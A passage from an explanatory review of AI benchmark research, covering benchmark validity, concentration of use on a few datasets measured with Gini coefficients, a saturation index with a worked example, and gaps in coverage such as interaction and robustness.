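Bohacek and colleagues also use the concepts to look for weaknesses in models. They score a model on each concept, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept strongly. Llama's worst concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and "Mathematical addition operator in calculations". Addition itself is unlikely to be a real weakness. Plus signs may be common in hard mathematics problems, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not control for difficulty.

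### Whether a benchmark covers the ability it names

Coverage also matters within a single benchmark. A test of "reasoning" should include the important parts of reasoning, a property psychologists call content validity. Content validity is one aspect of construct validity, the subject of *Measuring what Matters*.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini cut them to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. For each paper, the experts recorded how it defined the ability it tested, what tasks and metrics it used, and what evidence supported its claims.

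| Feature | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10 |
| Uses random sampling for at least some questions | 17.1 |
| Marks at least some answers by exact match | 81.3 |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0 |
| Gives evidence of its own validity | 53.4 |

Nearly half of the definitions were for abilities that researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness". About 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of them that way. Such a benchmark may be sound, but its designers have little basis for saying that its questions represent the whole ability.

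Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what its scores are claimed to show. The review judges GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but the problems also require reading comprehension, and success on them is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also leaves out papers that dealt only with technical matters such as speed or energy use, so the review cannot show how well researchers measure efficiency.

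### Which benchmarks people use, and for how long

A field can have many benchmarks and still depend on a few of them. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured this with data from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets. For each of 133 types of task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 (papers use all the datasets equally) to 1 (they all use the same one). For example, if seven papers used one dataset and three other datasets were used by one paper each, the coefficient would be 0.60 with the study's correction for small samples.

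The median for 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each research area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was weaker in language processing, where the direction of change varied between versions of their analysis. In most areas, more than half of papers used datasets created for another task, and a few elite institutions had produced the dominant datasets.

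Ott and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of 1,318 language benchmarks with any results, only half had results from three or more different dates. Among language datasets whose first results came in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. In a comparison of only 40 language and vision datasets, the popular ones more often had a leaderboard and several sub-tests, as GLUE did.

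The two studies are not independent, because both used Papers With Code. Ott and colleagues estimated that the site had about a third of all record-setting results. They based this on only 14 papers with such results in a sample of 365, so the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 60%.

Concentration on a few datasets is not necessarily bad, since a standard benchmark needs many users. The danger is that researchers then use those datasets to judge progress, including on tasks the datasets were not designed for.

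Heavily used benchmarks can also stop being informative. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* rates 29 of its 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the expected error in that gap:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

The saturation index is near 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with the error, and near 0 when the gap is large. The error calculation replaces the number of questions with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 90% and 88%. The calculation uses 100 questions instead, which gives an error of 4.4 points and a saturation of 0.82, rated "high". With all 10,000 questions, the error would be 0.44 points and the saturation almost zero.

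In the study's own checks of this choice, using the full number of questions left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category but changed their order little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Some explanations for saturation should also be treated with caution. Larger tests had lower saturation scores, but this is partly a result of the formula. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The finding that private test sets do not help prevent saturation comes from a comparison with only four private benchmarks.

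### Where the methods agree and disagree

Studies using quite different lists suggest that ease of marking has shaped what benchmarks cover. Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis on programming to clear instructions and answers that a program can check. *Measuring what Matters* reports heavy use of exact matching and convenient data, which is consistent with this explanation, as is Raji and colleagues' complaint about how GLUE's tasks were assembled.

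Two methods also suggest that too few tests cover dealing with people. The agent benchmarks rarely test interacting with others, and Bohacek and colleagues found that asking for more information was among the missing concepts. Their evidence is weak for the reasons above, but asking for information matters. In the British trial of medical advice, people often left out important details that a model could have asked about.

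The methods give different results for programming. It has far too many tests relative to employment, but a strong emphasis on technical work roughly matches the Claude prompts. Both comparisons are valid, since employment data describe the whole labour market and the prompts describe what people were already doing with one company's model. A developer of coding tools and a government planning for changes in employment would reasonably choose different lists.

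Findings on law appear to conflict because researchers examined different kinds of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues counted only tests for agents, and found almost none that involved carrying out legal work. Hand-made catalogues include tests in which a model reads a text and answers a question. They have a whole section on law, and LegalBench alone has 162 tasks.

Researchers could not have used most of these lists to find two of the gaps named in 2021, efficiency and robustness. O\*NET and the Claude data describe tasks, whereas efficiency and robustness describe how a model does any task. The Code of Practice does include unreliable behaviour on similar inputs, and Prandi and colleagues assigned about 36,000 questions to that category. But they noted that none of their six benchmarks systematically checks whether a small change to a question changes the answer.
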